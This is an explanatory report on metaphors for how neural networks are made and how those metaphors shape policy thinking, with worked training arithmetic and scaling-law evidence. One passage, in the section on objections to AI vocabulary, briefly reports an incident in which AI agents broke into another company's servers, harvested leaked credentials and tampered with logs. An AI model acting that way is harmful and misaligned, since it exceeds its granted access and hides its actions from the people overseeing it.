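# Metaphors for How Neural Networks Are Made, and Their Effect on Public and Regulatory Thinking

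## How a neural network is made, and what a metaphor adds

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, a family of neural networks that produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Developers use an automatic procedure called training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the program's errors or increase its rewards, instead of setting the weights by hand.

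People who explain to outsiders how neural networks are made usually use a comparison. Developers and critics have described the process as growing, engineering, teaching, breeding, summoning, or pasting together copies of other people's work. Each comparison suggests how far anyone can predict a model and who should answer for it, so these comparisons come up in arguments about law. To judge them, a reader has to know what literally happens, and can work through the smallest case with a pencil.

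### Training with one weight

Suppose someone wants a program that turns 2 into 6. They pick a formula, y = wx, which multiplies the input x by a single weight w. In a real network the formula is much longer, and engineers call its layout the architecture. The data consist of one example, in which x = 2 and the target is 6. The weight starts at an arbitrary value, here w = 1.

The next step is to define the loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce. Here it is the square of the gap between output and target. With w = 1, the output is 2, the gap is 4, and the loss is 16.

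The loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope at any point is 4(2w − 6). At w = 1 the slope is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss steeply. When there are many weights, the list of their slopes is called the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a short way down its own slope. Aalto University's course page *Training a neural network* gives the rule that the new value equals the old value minus the learning rate times the gradient. With a learning rate, or step size, of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16), or 1.8.

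| Updates so far | Weight w | Output 2w | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | about 2.07 | −5.76 |

Every further update closes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten of them w stands at about 2.99.

People chose the formula, the data, the error measure and the step size, but nobody typed in 2.28. That value came from arithmetic on their choices, which could have been bad. With a step size of 0.3, the first update moves w to 5.8 and the loss rises from 16 to 31.36. Aalto University warns that a step down the slope is not guaranteed to reduce the error.

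A programmer who already knew the rule would skip all of this and type y = 3x, as in ordinary software. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed it to. If the tip screen malfunctions, an engineer can look for the line responsible. Large conventional programs surprise their makers too, but somebody wrote each line to do something, whereas nobody wrote the 2.28.

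Both kinds of software also appear together in the same product. In *Baking a Model*, the programmer Kent Beck (2026) points out that developers still build the user interface around a model with conventional programming, and that only the model itself, which he calls "a bag of numbers", comes from training.

### From one weight to billions

Training was unnecessary with one weight, since anyone can solve 2w = 6, but the end point is no longer obvious with even two. Suppose the toy program has weights a and b and its output is (a + b)x. Any pair that adds up to 3 then gives a perfect answer. Gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount in this program, so if they start at a = 1 and b = 0, they end at 2 and 1, while if they start at 0 and 1, they end at 1 and 2. Someone who knew the data and the method but not the starting values could not predict either weight. The value a =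 2 also means nothing on its own, because what it contributes depends on b.

The classic teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits, which 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* works through. The network takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through two intermediate layers of 16 units, and puts out ten numbers, one for each digit. Its 13,002 adjustable numbers start out random, so its first outputs are junk. Nobody can solve for the best setting directly, so training moves step by step downhill on a landscape where height is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The landscape may have many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on where it began and isn't guaranteed to be the deepest. 3Blue1Brown defines "learning" here as changing the numbers to reduce the loss, and remarks that seeing it this way makes the process look less like science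 fiction and more like a calculus exercise.

Language models are trained by the same method to predict the next word. *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, an explainer by Tim Lee and Sean Trott in Understanding AI, uses the fragment "I like my coffee with cream and", where the target is "sugar". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave "sugar" a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the network to calculate the slope for every weight at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

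The best-documented neural networks are those whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, along with the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. The larger model has 32 billion weights. In pre-training, the first stage, it processed about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other text, in batches of 8 million. This took roughly two-thirds of a million updates like those in the table above, each applied to all 32 billion weights. The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and on a further 100 billion that included long documents.

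Post-training followed, which turns a text predictor into something people can use. The team trained the model on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which answers that pass a check earn a reward. The process took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding earlier research. Leading commercial systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts. The report also states that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An account of model-making that stops at pre-training, with text going in and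 some sort of mind coming out, therefore omits an increasingly important part of the work.

### What developers choose, influence and discover

Sorted by how much say the developers have, the ingredients come out roughly like this.

- Developers choose directly the architecture, the number of weights, the method for drawing random starting values, the sources of data and their proportions, the loss function, the rewards, the step size, and when to stop. They also choose which tests to run and whether to release the result.
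- They influence what the model is good at, its tone, how long its answers run, and which requests it tends to refuse. They do this through the choices above and cannot set any of it to an exact value.
- They find out afterwards what values the weights took, which internal mechanisms those values make up, which abilities appeared that nobody trained for, and how the model behaves in situations that no test covered.

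The boundaries are less clear than a list suggests. A person enters the step size, but for one stage of post-training Ettinger and colleagues tried four values in parallel for 36 hours and then picked among the results because, they say, theory is less developed for post-training than for pre-training. Growers use trial plots and aircraft engineers use wind tunnels, so this trial and error doesn't favour either metaphor.

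People disagree about how much influence developers have over a model. Amodei says developers can set "the basic architecture", the broad type of data and the high-level algorithm, and that the model's mechanisms then "emerge organically". That understates what the Olmo team did. They balanced their sources, repeated the higher-quality text more often, added material aimed at particular skills, and tested candidate mixtures on smaller models before spending money on the large one. They steered the model a great deal, though only from outside, using scores, and without specifying any of its mechanisms.

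In an essay on the growth metaphor, *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Trott separates two things developers have to find out afterwards. The first is which abilities have appeared as by-products of learning to predict text. The second is how the weights produce a given behaviour, which researchers may not know even when they can read every weight of an open model. His explainer with Lee shows how much work the second can take. Researchers at Redwood Research wanted to know why GPT-2, an early and small language model, completed "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer to nine components, some of which copied names forward while others blocked the repeated name. The analysis took five people and a 25-page paper, and according to Understanding AI it still didn't explain why the model expected a name there at all.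 Methods have improved since that work in 2022, but researchers still do this kind of analysis on finished models.

None of this makes a model's behaviour random. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten training runs at each of five small model sizes, with different starting weights and data order each time, and reports highly consistent training overall, with a few outliers. The metaphors tend to conflate being unable to foresee a model's weights with being unable to foresee its behaviour.

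### What the word "grown" carries over

The standard modern account of metaphor comes from *Metaphors We Live By*, in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson write that the essence of metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". The familiar thing is the source and the thing described is the target. When people say that someone attacked a claim, shot down an argument or won a debate, war is the source and argument is the target. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, where participants aim at balance and nobody wins. They suggest that people there would behave so differently that outsiders might not recognise what they were doing as arguing.

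A metaphor also has entailments, conclusions that it encourages hearers to carry over from source to target. Lakoff and Johnson use the word more narrowly, for links between metaphors. For example, if time is money, then it is a limited resource, and therefore a valuable commodity that one can waste or invest. The broader sense is the useful one for policy because it covers whatever else people might conclude about a model if they think of it as a plant.

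Trott points out that the verb "grow" can describe what plants do or what people do to plants. The sentence "ChatGPT was grown" therefore implies that a person grew it, whereas a comparison with dark matter, another thing nobody fully understands, would not. A gardener sets the soil, planting depth, water and light but does not directly control the growth. Similarly, engineers set the data, starting weights, training objective and architecture but typically do not control the mechanisms that result. Practitioners also call the number that fixes the random starting weights the "seed."

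The phrase fits well, which explains why it caught on among people who make models professionally. It corrects a mistake outsiders naturally make, which is to assume that someone at the company must understand how the model works in the way that someone understands how a toaster oven works.

The word also obscures specific facts about models. Developers can read every weight, copy a model exactly, and restore an earlier version, none of which a gardener can do with a plant. The Olmo team published its saved copies so that others could do the same. Amodei himself reports that Anthropic amplified one internal feature of a Claude model until it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Plants have needs of their own and keep growing when the gardener is away, while a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed until someone runs more training. A garden also suggests a modest, rather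 innocent activity, whereas making a model can involve a cluster of a thousand chips and managers who decide when to release it.

Beck compares pre-training to leaving dough to proof overnight in the refrigerator, where nobody can meddle with it, and post-training to shaping and cooking it. Unlike "grown", this separates the two stages and puts a baker in charge of the result. He concedes that baking fails to capture how collaborative and reversible post-training is. It is also an imperfect fit for pre-training, since he describes the team taking snapshots, watching for trouble and restarting. Lee and Trott compare adjusting weights to turning a shower knob until the temperature is right, which implies nearly complete control. Trott has also used the growth metaphor for the same models. The two metaphors are compatible because the knob describes a single update, while the plant describes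 the result of a very large number of them.

A metaphor can convey surprise without involving anything alive. Trott also imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust, only to find, to their astonishment, that it has learned to drive. Every part is visible, but nobody knows which cogs do the steering. The image comes from engineering but still conveys opacity, which suggests that growing and building are less opposed than the slogan "grown, not made" implies.

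He ultimately prefers to use no metaphor. He writes, in effect, that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them. Unlike "grown" on its own, this description makes clear what is unknown.

### Whether the description changes the conclusion

Much recent writing assumes that such word choices have consequences. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) states that metaphors for AI "actively shape public understanding, regulatory responses, and institutional trust". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of humanlike language, repeats a claim from earlier work that metaphorical framing influences policy preferences. The claim is plausible, but this report needs to test whether descriptions of how neural networks are made change what people conclude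 about policy or only express what they already think.

Amodei's essay shows why reading texts won't settle how much a metaphor adds. He says that AI systems are grown more than built, and recommends that governments restrict the export of advanced chips and require companies to disclose their safety practices. But his case rests on the literal premise that developers cannot currently look inside a model and rule out dangerous behaviour, so it would stand without the comparisons to a plant and a bacterial colony. The metaphor may only have illustrated a conclusion he had already reached, or it may do much to persuade readers who skip the technical parts, and the essay would read the same either way.

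Someone who hears that models are grown, and then comes to favour stricter testing, may simply be responding to a new fact: that no one wrote the weights. A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in judgment that wording causes while the facts given stay the same. To find one, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same account of training, one in Trott's literal terms and the other with the gardener added, and then ask both what the law should require. Comparing "grown" with no description at all, or with "engineered" and no further explanation, would mix the effect of the word with the effect of the information it conveys.

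## What developers and critics have said since 1950

People were choosing among these metaphors long before anyone thought to measure their effect on listeners. The written record can show who used each comparison, to whom, and to make what point, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Much of the vocabulary is older than large language models, although recent essays give the impression that the strangeness of these models forced their makers to adopt new words. Speakers have since used several of the comparisons for new purposes.

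### Children, embryos and expert systems

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, Alan Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. He reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job if they threw nothing away. Turing thought a faster method was desirable, which led him to the idea of a machine that could be taught like a child.

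Turing's faster method combined teaching with breeding to save labour. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the first program would be short. He expected to need several attempts to find a good child machine, and he compared this search to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

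Turing recognized this drawback of learning machines, and his description of it is still one of the more careful ones. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, simulated on a large IBM computer. After fifty trials it could tell left from right. The New York Times called it "the embryo of an electronic computer" and reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Unlike the modern growth metaphor, "embryo" was a claim about what the machine would become, and it amounted to a promise, since a healthy embryo becomes an adult. Rosenblatt later compared the press to a pack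 of happy bloodhounds. The hardware version of the perceptron, built after the simulation, stored its weights in adjustable resistors turned by small electric motors.

By the 1970s most AI researchers wrote their programs' rules by hand, and the misleading names were now inside the programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), written for a newsletter his colleagues read, AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believes, without further evidence, that the program understands. McDermott suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing. The same test can be applied to metaphors for neural networks. Replacing "grown" with G0034 while keeping the explanation that usually comes with it leaves the informative statement that nobody wrote the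 weights, whereas replacing "embryo" in the same way leaves only a forecast.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University was meanwhile promoting "knowledge engineering". A knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who treated blood infections, and turned the answers into several hundred if-then rules. Feigenbaum set out the idea for fellow researchers in a 1977 paper whose title began *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* and also called the work engineering. The word "engineering" was close to literal, because a person had written each rule. People who say that AI used to be built usually have expert systems of this kind in mind.

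A well-known earlier use of the growing metaphor concerned hand-written software. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, advised software engineers to grow programs rather than build them. He argued that the building metaphor had outlived its usefulness because programs had become too complicated to specify fully in advance. He wanted teams to get a minimal version running first and then add to it bit by bit, with people still writing every line. Speakers now use much the same words to distinguish neural networks from ordinary software, and a listener can't tell from the words alone which kind of growing they mean.

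### Alchemy

The harshest of the older comparisons was also first applied to hand-written programs. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He found that work on programs for playing games, solving problems, translating languages and recognising patterns had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled. He used alchemy to show that a method can produce real results and still never reach its goal. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold.

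Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, revived the word in December 2017 with a different complaint. He was accepting an award at NIPS, then the best-known conference on neural networks, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. He said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, in that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but it bothered him how little anyone in machine learning could explain. He described an engineer whose network broke after another team changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. He said alchemy was good enough for sharing photos, but the people in the room were now building systems for health care and public debate, and he wanted those to rest on rigorous, verifiable knowledge.

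Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in a public post that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the attitude behind the comparison was dangerous, and blamed it for the years when the field abandoned neural networks despite ample evidence that they worked.

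LeCun's history is broadly right, but it answers a claim that Rahimi hadn't quite made. Rahimi accepted that practice can precede theory, and asked what people may responsibly deploy in the meantime. The steam engine is a poor example for dismissing that question, because boilers killed a great many passengers before the theory was developed, and the US Congress ordered steamboat inspections in 1838 without waiting for it.

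Neither man disputed that nobody could fully explain why the networks worked as well as they did. Rahimi's word, "alchemy", blamed the practitioners, who ought to know better, and a chief executive would be unlikely to use it in public about his own company's products. "Grown", which soon became a common way to make the same admission, attributes the difficulty to the kind of thing being made.

### Software, ghosts and copies

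Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, extended the engineering metaphor in *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay for programmers. He contrasted code that people write in a programming language with code that consists of a network's weights. For the second kind, the programmer collects the data and picks the architecture, which Karpathy counted as the source code. Training then compiles them into the finished program, much as a compiler turns readable code into machine instructions. His essay shows that a person can use the engineering metaphor and still admit that networks are opaque. He warned that developers would sometimes have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't.

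Eight years later, in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy used another image, writing that research on language models was about "summoning ghosts", not building animals. He was disputing the idea that AI should learn from experience as animals do. Evolution shapes an animal before it is born, whereas a language model starts out by imitating human documents. "Ghost" is a fair name for something made from the writings of people who are absent or dead.

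Elon Musk had used the same verb in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." In the same answer, he said that there should perhaps be some regulatory oversight. He compared the situation to stories in which a man with holy water is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong. Musk used "summoning" to talk about control, whereas Karpathy used it to talk about where the material comes from, so a tally of how often people say "summon" would combine two different ideas.

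Critics prefer metaphors that, like Karpathy's ghosts, present models as made from human work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data without reference to meaning. In January 2023, artists suing the makers of an image generator called it a collage tool. The next month, the writer Ted Chiang wrote in The New Yorker that ChatGPT was a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that fills in lost detail with plausible guesses. These metaphors draw attention to the people whose work went into the models, whom the metaphor of a gardener and a plant leaves out.

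### How "grown" travelled

Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic, who leads a team that studies the internal structure of models. Amodei says Olah is "fond of saying" it. Spoken remarks leave few dated records, so nobody can date the first use with confidence, but Olah's interviews and talks show how the idea developed.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism had landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do. Biologists, he said, would be fighting each other for the right to study it. He also asked them to imagine that somebody had found a binary with the same abilities floating on the internet in 2012. Everybody, he said, would rush to reverse engineer it, or work out how it operates from the finished program. He plainly saw no conflict between the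 biological image and the software one, and neither includes a developer. Olah wanted people to be curious about a finished object, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who made it.

In February 2023, Olah spoke to researchers, some of whom, he suspected, thought his field was worthless. A colleague had once told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was bullshit. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) responded mainly in the language of engineering. In ordinary software, people write a plan, then source code, and then compile the code into a binary. With a neural network, they go directly from an objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". He guessed that understanding an interesting network would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system,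 but pointed out that nobody gives up on understanding cells because biology is difficult.

Olah and Karpathy both use the compiler metaphor, but they disagree about whether a neural network has source code. The Olmo team published its data and training code. On Karpathy's account that release included the source, while on Olah's there was none to publish. Karpathy is right in that developers change a model by changing its data, just as programmers change a program by changing its source. But when a program goes wrong, programmers mostly use the source to find the line responsible. Olah is right in that a developer who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer can't look up such a line in several trillion tokens of text.

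The full growth image appears in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an episode in which Olah was also a guest. Olah said of neural networks that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". In his image, people design the architecture, which is a scaffold, and create the objective, which is like a light. The circuits inside the model, the connected parts that carry out a computation, start from something random and grow along the scaffold towards the light. This image is better than the verb "grow" alone because it separates what developers supply from what they discover. Olah used it to explain a research method. If nobody designed the mechanisms, a researcher has to look at what is there and shouldn't guess in advance.

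Amodei carried the phrase to readers outside the field in April 2025. In a footnote to his comparison with a plant, he added a trellis and the choice of species to the gardener's usual water and sunlight. The footnote also lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, cellular automata (simple grid programs that produce complicated patterns) and the development of the human brain. Like Trott's machine of cogs and levers, snowflakes and economies are not alive, but they resemble the plant in that simple conditions can produce structures too intricate to predict.

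Other writers soon took up the phrase for different purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used "Grown, Not Crafted" as a chapter title in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which argues that nobody should make superhuman AI by present methods. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, used the scaffold image again that October in an essay that called AI a creature. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described training as more an art than a science and closer to growing than to building. He had written in the earlier essay that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it. All three describe how models come about in much the same way, so their disagreement must have another source.

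The phrase reached its largest audience on May 25, 2026, when Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, about AI. In paragraph 98, he writes that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how the systems work. He describes them as "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" because developers don't design every detail but create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He concludes that scientists should do more research and that everyone should exercise moral and spiritual discernment. The National Herald, an Indian newspaper, reprinted the passage under the Pope's name with a headline that described AI as a tool, *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*.

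He also restricts the metaphor more firmly than the engineers do. A few paragraphs later he writes that these systems don't feel joy or pain and don't mature through relationships. He describes their learning as statistical adaptation to data and feedback, which "does not imply inner growth". When he writes that the intelligence "grows", in quotation marks, he is describing how a structure came about, not what it is like to be a person. Anyone who cites paragraph 98 as a sign that the Church regards AI as a kind of living thing has overlooked this later passage.

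Olah (2026) told clergy and other guests at the presentation in the Vatican that AI systems are not engineered as a bridge or an airplane is (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). Engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part and know the physics that acts on it. Models, he said, are grown, on a structure roughly modelled after the brain and on an inheritance of human thought and speech. In 2017, LeCun had used the airplane as an example of a machine that people made before they understood it. Both uses are fair, because LeCun was referring to the early days of flight and Olah to a modern aircraft. Neither comparison shows whether neural networks will always be opaque or are opaque only in their early years.

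Olah also said that his team finds internal states in models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he doesn't know what this means. The Pope's text also describes models as grown or cultivated but, unlike Olah, rules out any joy or pain in them.

He opened with the commercial pressure, geopolitical pressure and personal ambition that act on every leading AI company, including his own, and asked for critics outside those incentives. This practical conclusion did not depend much on the plant comparison, but the comparison added a reason for inviting the clergy. If a model is a little like a fictional character brought to life, as he suggested, somebody has to decide what character it should be, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that.

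By October 2026 the phrase was a truism in writing about AI policy, and some researchers were using it to guide their work. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed that neurons that respond to unrelated things make sense once a researcher traces how they developed during training. He thinks a neuron known since 2017 for responding to both cats and cars detects V-shapes. He may be wrong, but his proposal shows that people can think of networks as grown and still try to explain them, as botanists study growth to explain plants.

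In December, *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) shifted the comparison from gardening to farming, for a general audience who think of AI as the same sort of thing as a dishwasher. Ruby defines a technology as anything that people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes canals and dogs but not natural rivers or wolves. The engineer who designed a car could, given time, explain every part, but nobody designed a horse that way. The comparison brings back the breeding half of Turing's plan. It also corrects a weakness in the word "grown", which can suggest something that came up by itself, whereas wheat and dogs are the way they are because people kept choosing among the variants. But it still makes the process sound slow and communal, when a handful of companies can produce a new model within months.

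### Speakers who both grow and build

Hardly anyone who says "grown" stops saying "built".

| Speaker and date | Growth language | Building language in the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Olah on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | "we grow them" | weights as a compiled binary to reverse engineer |
| Amodei, April 2025 | a plant or a bacterial colony | democracies should "build and wield" AI before autocracies do |
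| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | "Grown, Not Crafted" | the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Pope Leo XIV, May 2026 | "cultivated" | "those who design them", in the sentence before |
| Olah, May 2026 | "They are grown" | "those of us who are building this" |

In these five cases, the speakers mostly say "grow" when discussing the mechanism inside a model and how it came to be there, and "build" or "design" when discussing a person, company or country that decides to make a model. Olah's account of the compiled binary is the exception because it applies software language to the mechanism itself, though people also find binaries hard to read. A hostile reader could still accuse companies of taking credit for building their models while pleading ignorance because the models were grown. That might happen, and it would be worth catching.

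Speakers slip when they use one verb for both the weights and the model. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah described the organism-like thing "that we actually create", and a few sentences later said of the finished system, "We didn't write it. We didn't create it." The first denial is true of the weights, but the second is false of the model if "create" has its ordinary meaning, because Anthropic employs people to create it. This was a live conversation lasting several hours, and nobody should read much into one stray verb. Still, it is easy when speaking to move from "we didn't write it" to "we didn't create it", which means something very different, and the word "grown" makes that move easier.

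### Objections to the whole vocabulary

Some critics would reject much more than the plant metaphor. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that terms such as "neural network", "learn" and "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods, distort people's understanding and derail legal and policy frameworks. He was writing for readers who follow technology policy, a few days after President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he now preferred the name "super intelligence".

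The case against "hallucination" is the most fully developed. Sinha takes it from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the word a category mistake. It suggests that a model, like a person who hallucinates, normally perceives the world correctly and has temporarily stopped doing so. But the model produces a false date the same way it produces a true one, by predicting plausible text. The word could therefore mislead a regulator into expecting a cure for errors rather than treating them as a standing feature of the product.

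Sinha's complaint about incident reports is less convincing. He objects to phrases such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" for the episode in which OpenAI's agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his own plain retelling, the agents bypass barriers, harvest leaked credentials and tamper with logs. Those verbs also imply agency, and it is difficult to see how he could have reported what happened without them. He also describes a language model as a "text-prediction engine", which is a metaphor from mechanical engineering.

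Sinha's argument may not apply to "grown". Sinha mainly objects that words like "learn" falsely equate statistical optimisation with biological thought. Plants don't think, so comparing a model to wheat doesn't credit it with a mind. A critic of "grown" would have to argue instead that the word hides the people who chose the data and decided on the release.

John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term from that first use, one that grouped diverse problems together and kept the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. The term still covers diverse programs, including ones that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces. Bender thinks the single name leads people to imagine that one technology does all of this.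 Her point also applies to the present dispute, though neither side mentions this much. "AI is grown" can't be true of everything called AI, since people wrote the rules of the classic chess programs by hand. Legislators who based a law on that claim would first have to specify which systems they meant.

A milder position is to keep the metaphors and add more. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a newsletter essay, treats metaphors as abstractions, which are both useful and dangerous because they leave out information. It criticizes a debate in which both sides picture AI as a future god and differ over whether to fear it. The essay comes from a camp that prefers to picture AI as a social and cultural technology, but it calls for a wider range of metaphors instead of promoting only that one. This is sensible advice for anyone drafting a rule. Legislators may forget to ask who chose the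 data if they have heard neural networks compared only to plants, or assume that someone at the company can explain the design if they have heard them compared only to products.

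## How well the metaphors fit the technical evidence

People who argue over "grown" and "built" often conflate three abilities: predicting what a model will do, steering it towards what developers want, and explaining how it produces an answer. Developers can have one of these without the others, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't move the moon, and most drivers can drive without being able to explain a gearbox. Researchers have tried to measure all three abilities for neural networks, and the results fit different metaphors.

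### Predicting the average error

Developers can forecast a large model's average error before they train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version of the curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

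L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is Hoffmann's estimate of the error that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as N and D increase.

DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Hoffmann's team calculated that a much smaller model trained on far more text would perform better for roughly the same computation. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. They trained that model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a large multiple-choice exam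 on which it scored about 67.6% to Gopher's 60%. The team used a formula to choose Chinchilla's size before training it, which is engineering in the ordinary sense of the word.

The returns from scaling diminish quickly. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times the text would take about a hundred times the computation but lower the predicted loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's perplexity of about 6.9 means that its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and the hundredfold increase would reduce that number to about 6.1. OpenAI evidently trusts the measure. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the company published how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and proposed using the figure to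 pace AI development.

Researchers fitted these constants to data rather than deriving them from a theory of language. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who reconstructed Hoffmann's data in 2024, got a floor of 1.82 and different exponents. The formula therefore resembles an agronomist's table of yield against fertiliser more than the physics of a bridge. Smooth scaling refutes the idea that models are unpredictable because they are grown, but it doesn't refute the growth metaphor itself, since farmers also predict harvests.

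### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model's average loss does not show which tasks it can do. Jason Wei and colleagues made this point in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On simple arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, and then scores jumped at 13 billion weights. For a while, this was the best scientific support for comparing a model to a plant that grows unpredictably.

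Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests used one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily, its chance of getting the whole answer right stays near zero at first and then rises steeply.

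| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column improves gradually, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The calculation assumes errors on different tokens are independent. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, GPT-3's jump became a smooth improvement.

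Their argument explains many of the jumps, but users often care about the all-or-nothing score that produces the sharp curve. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct, for example, still goes to the wrong account. The argument shows that a forecaster who tracked the model's chance of getting each token right could have predicted the jump, but it doesn't show that there was no jump.

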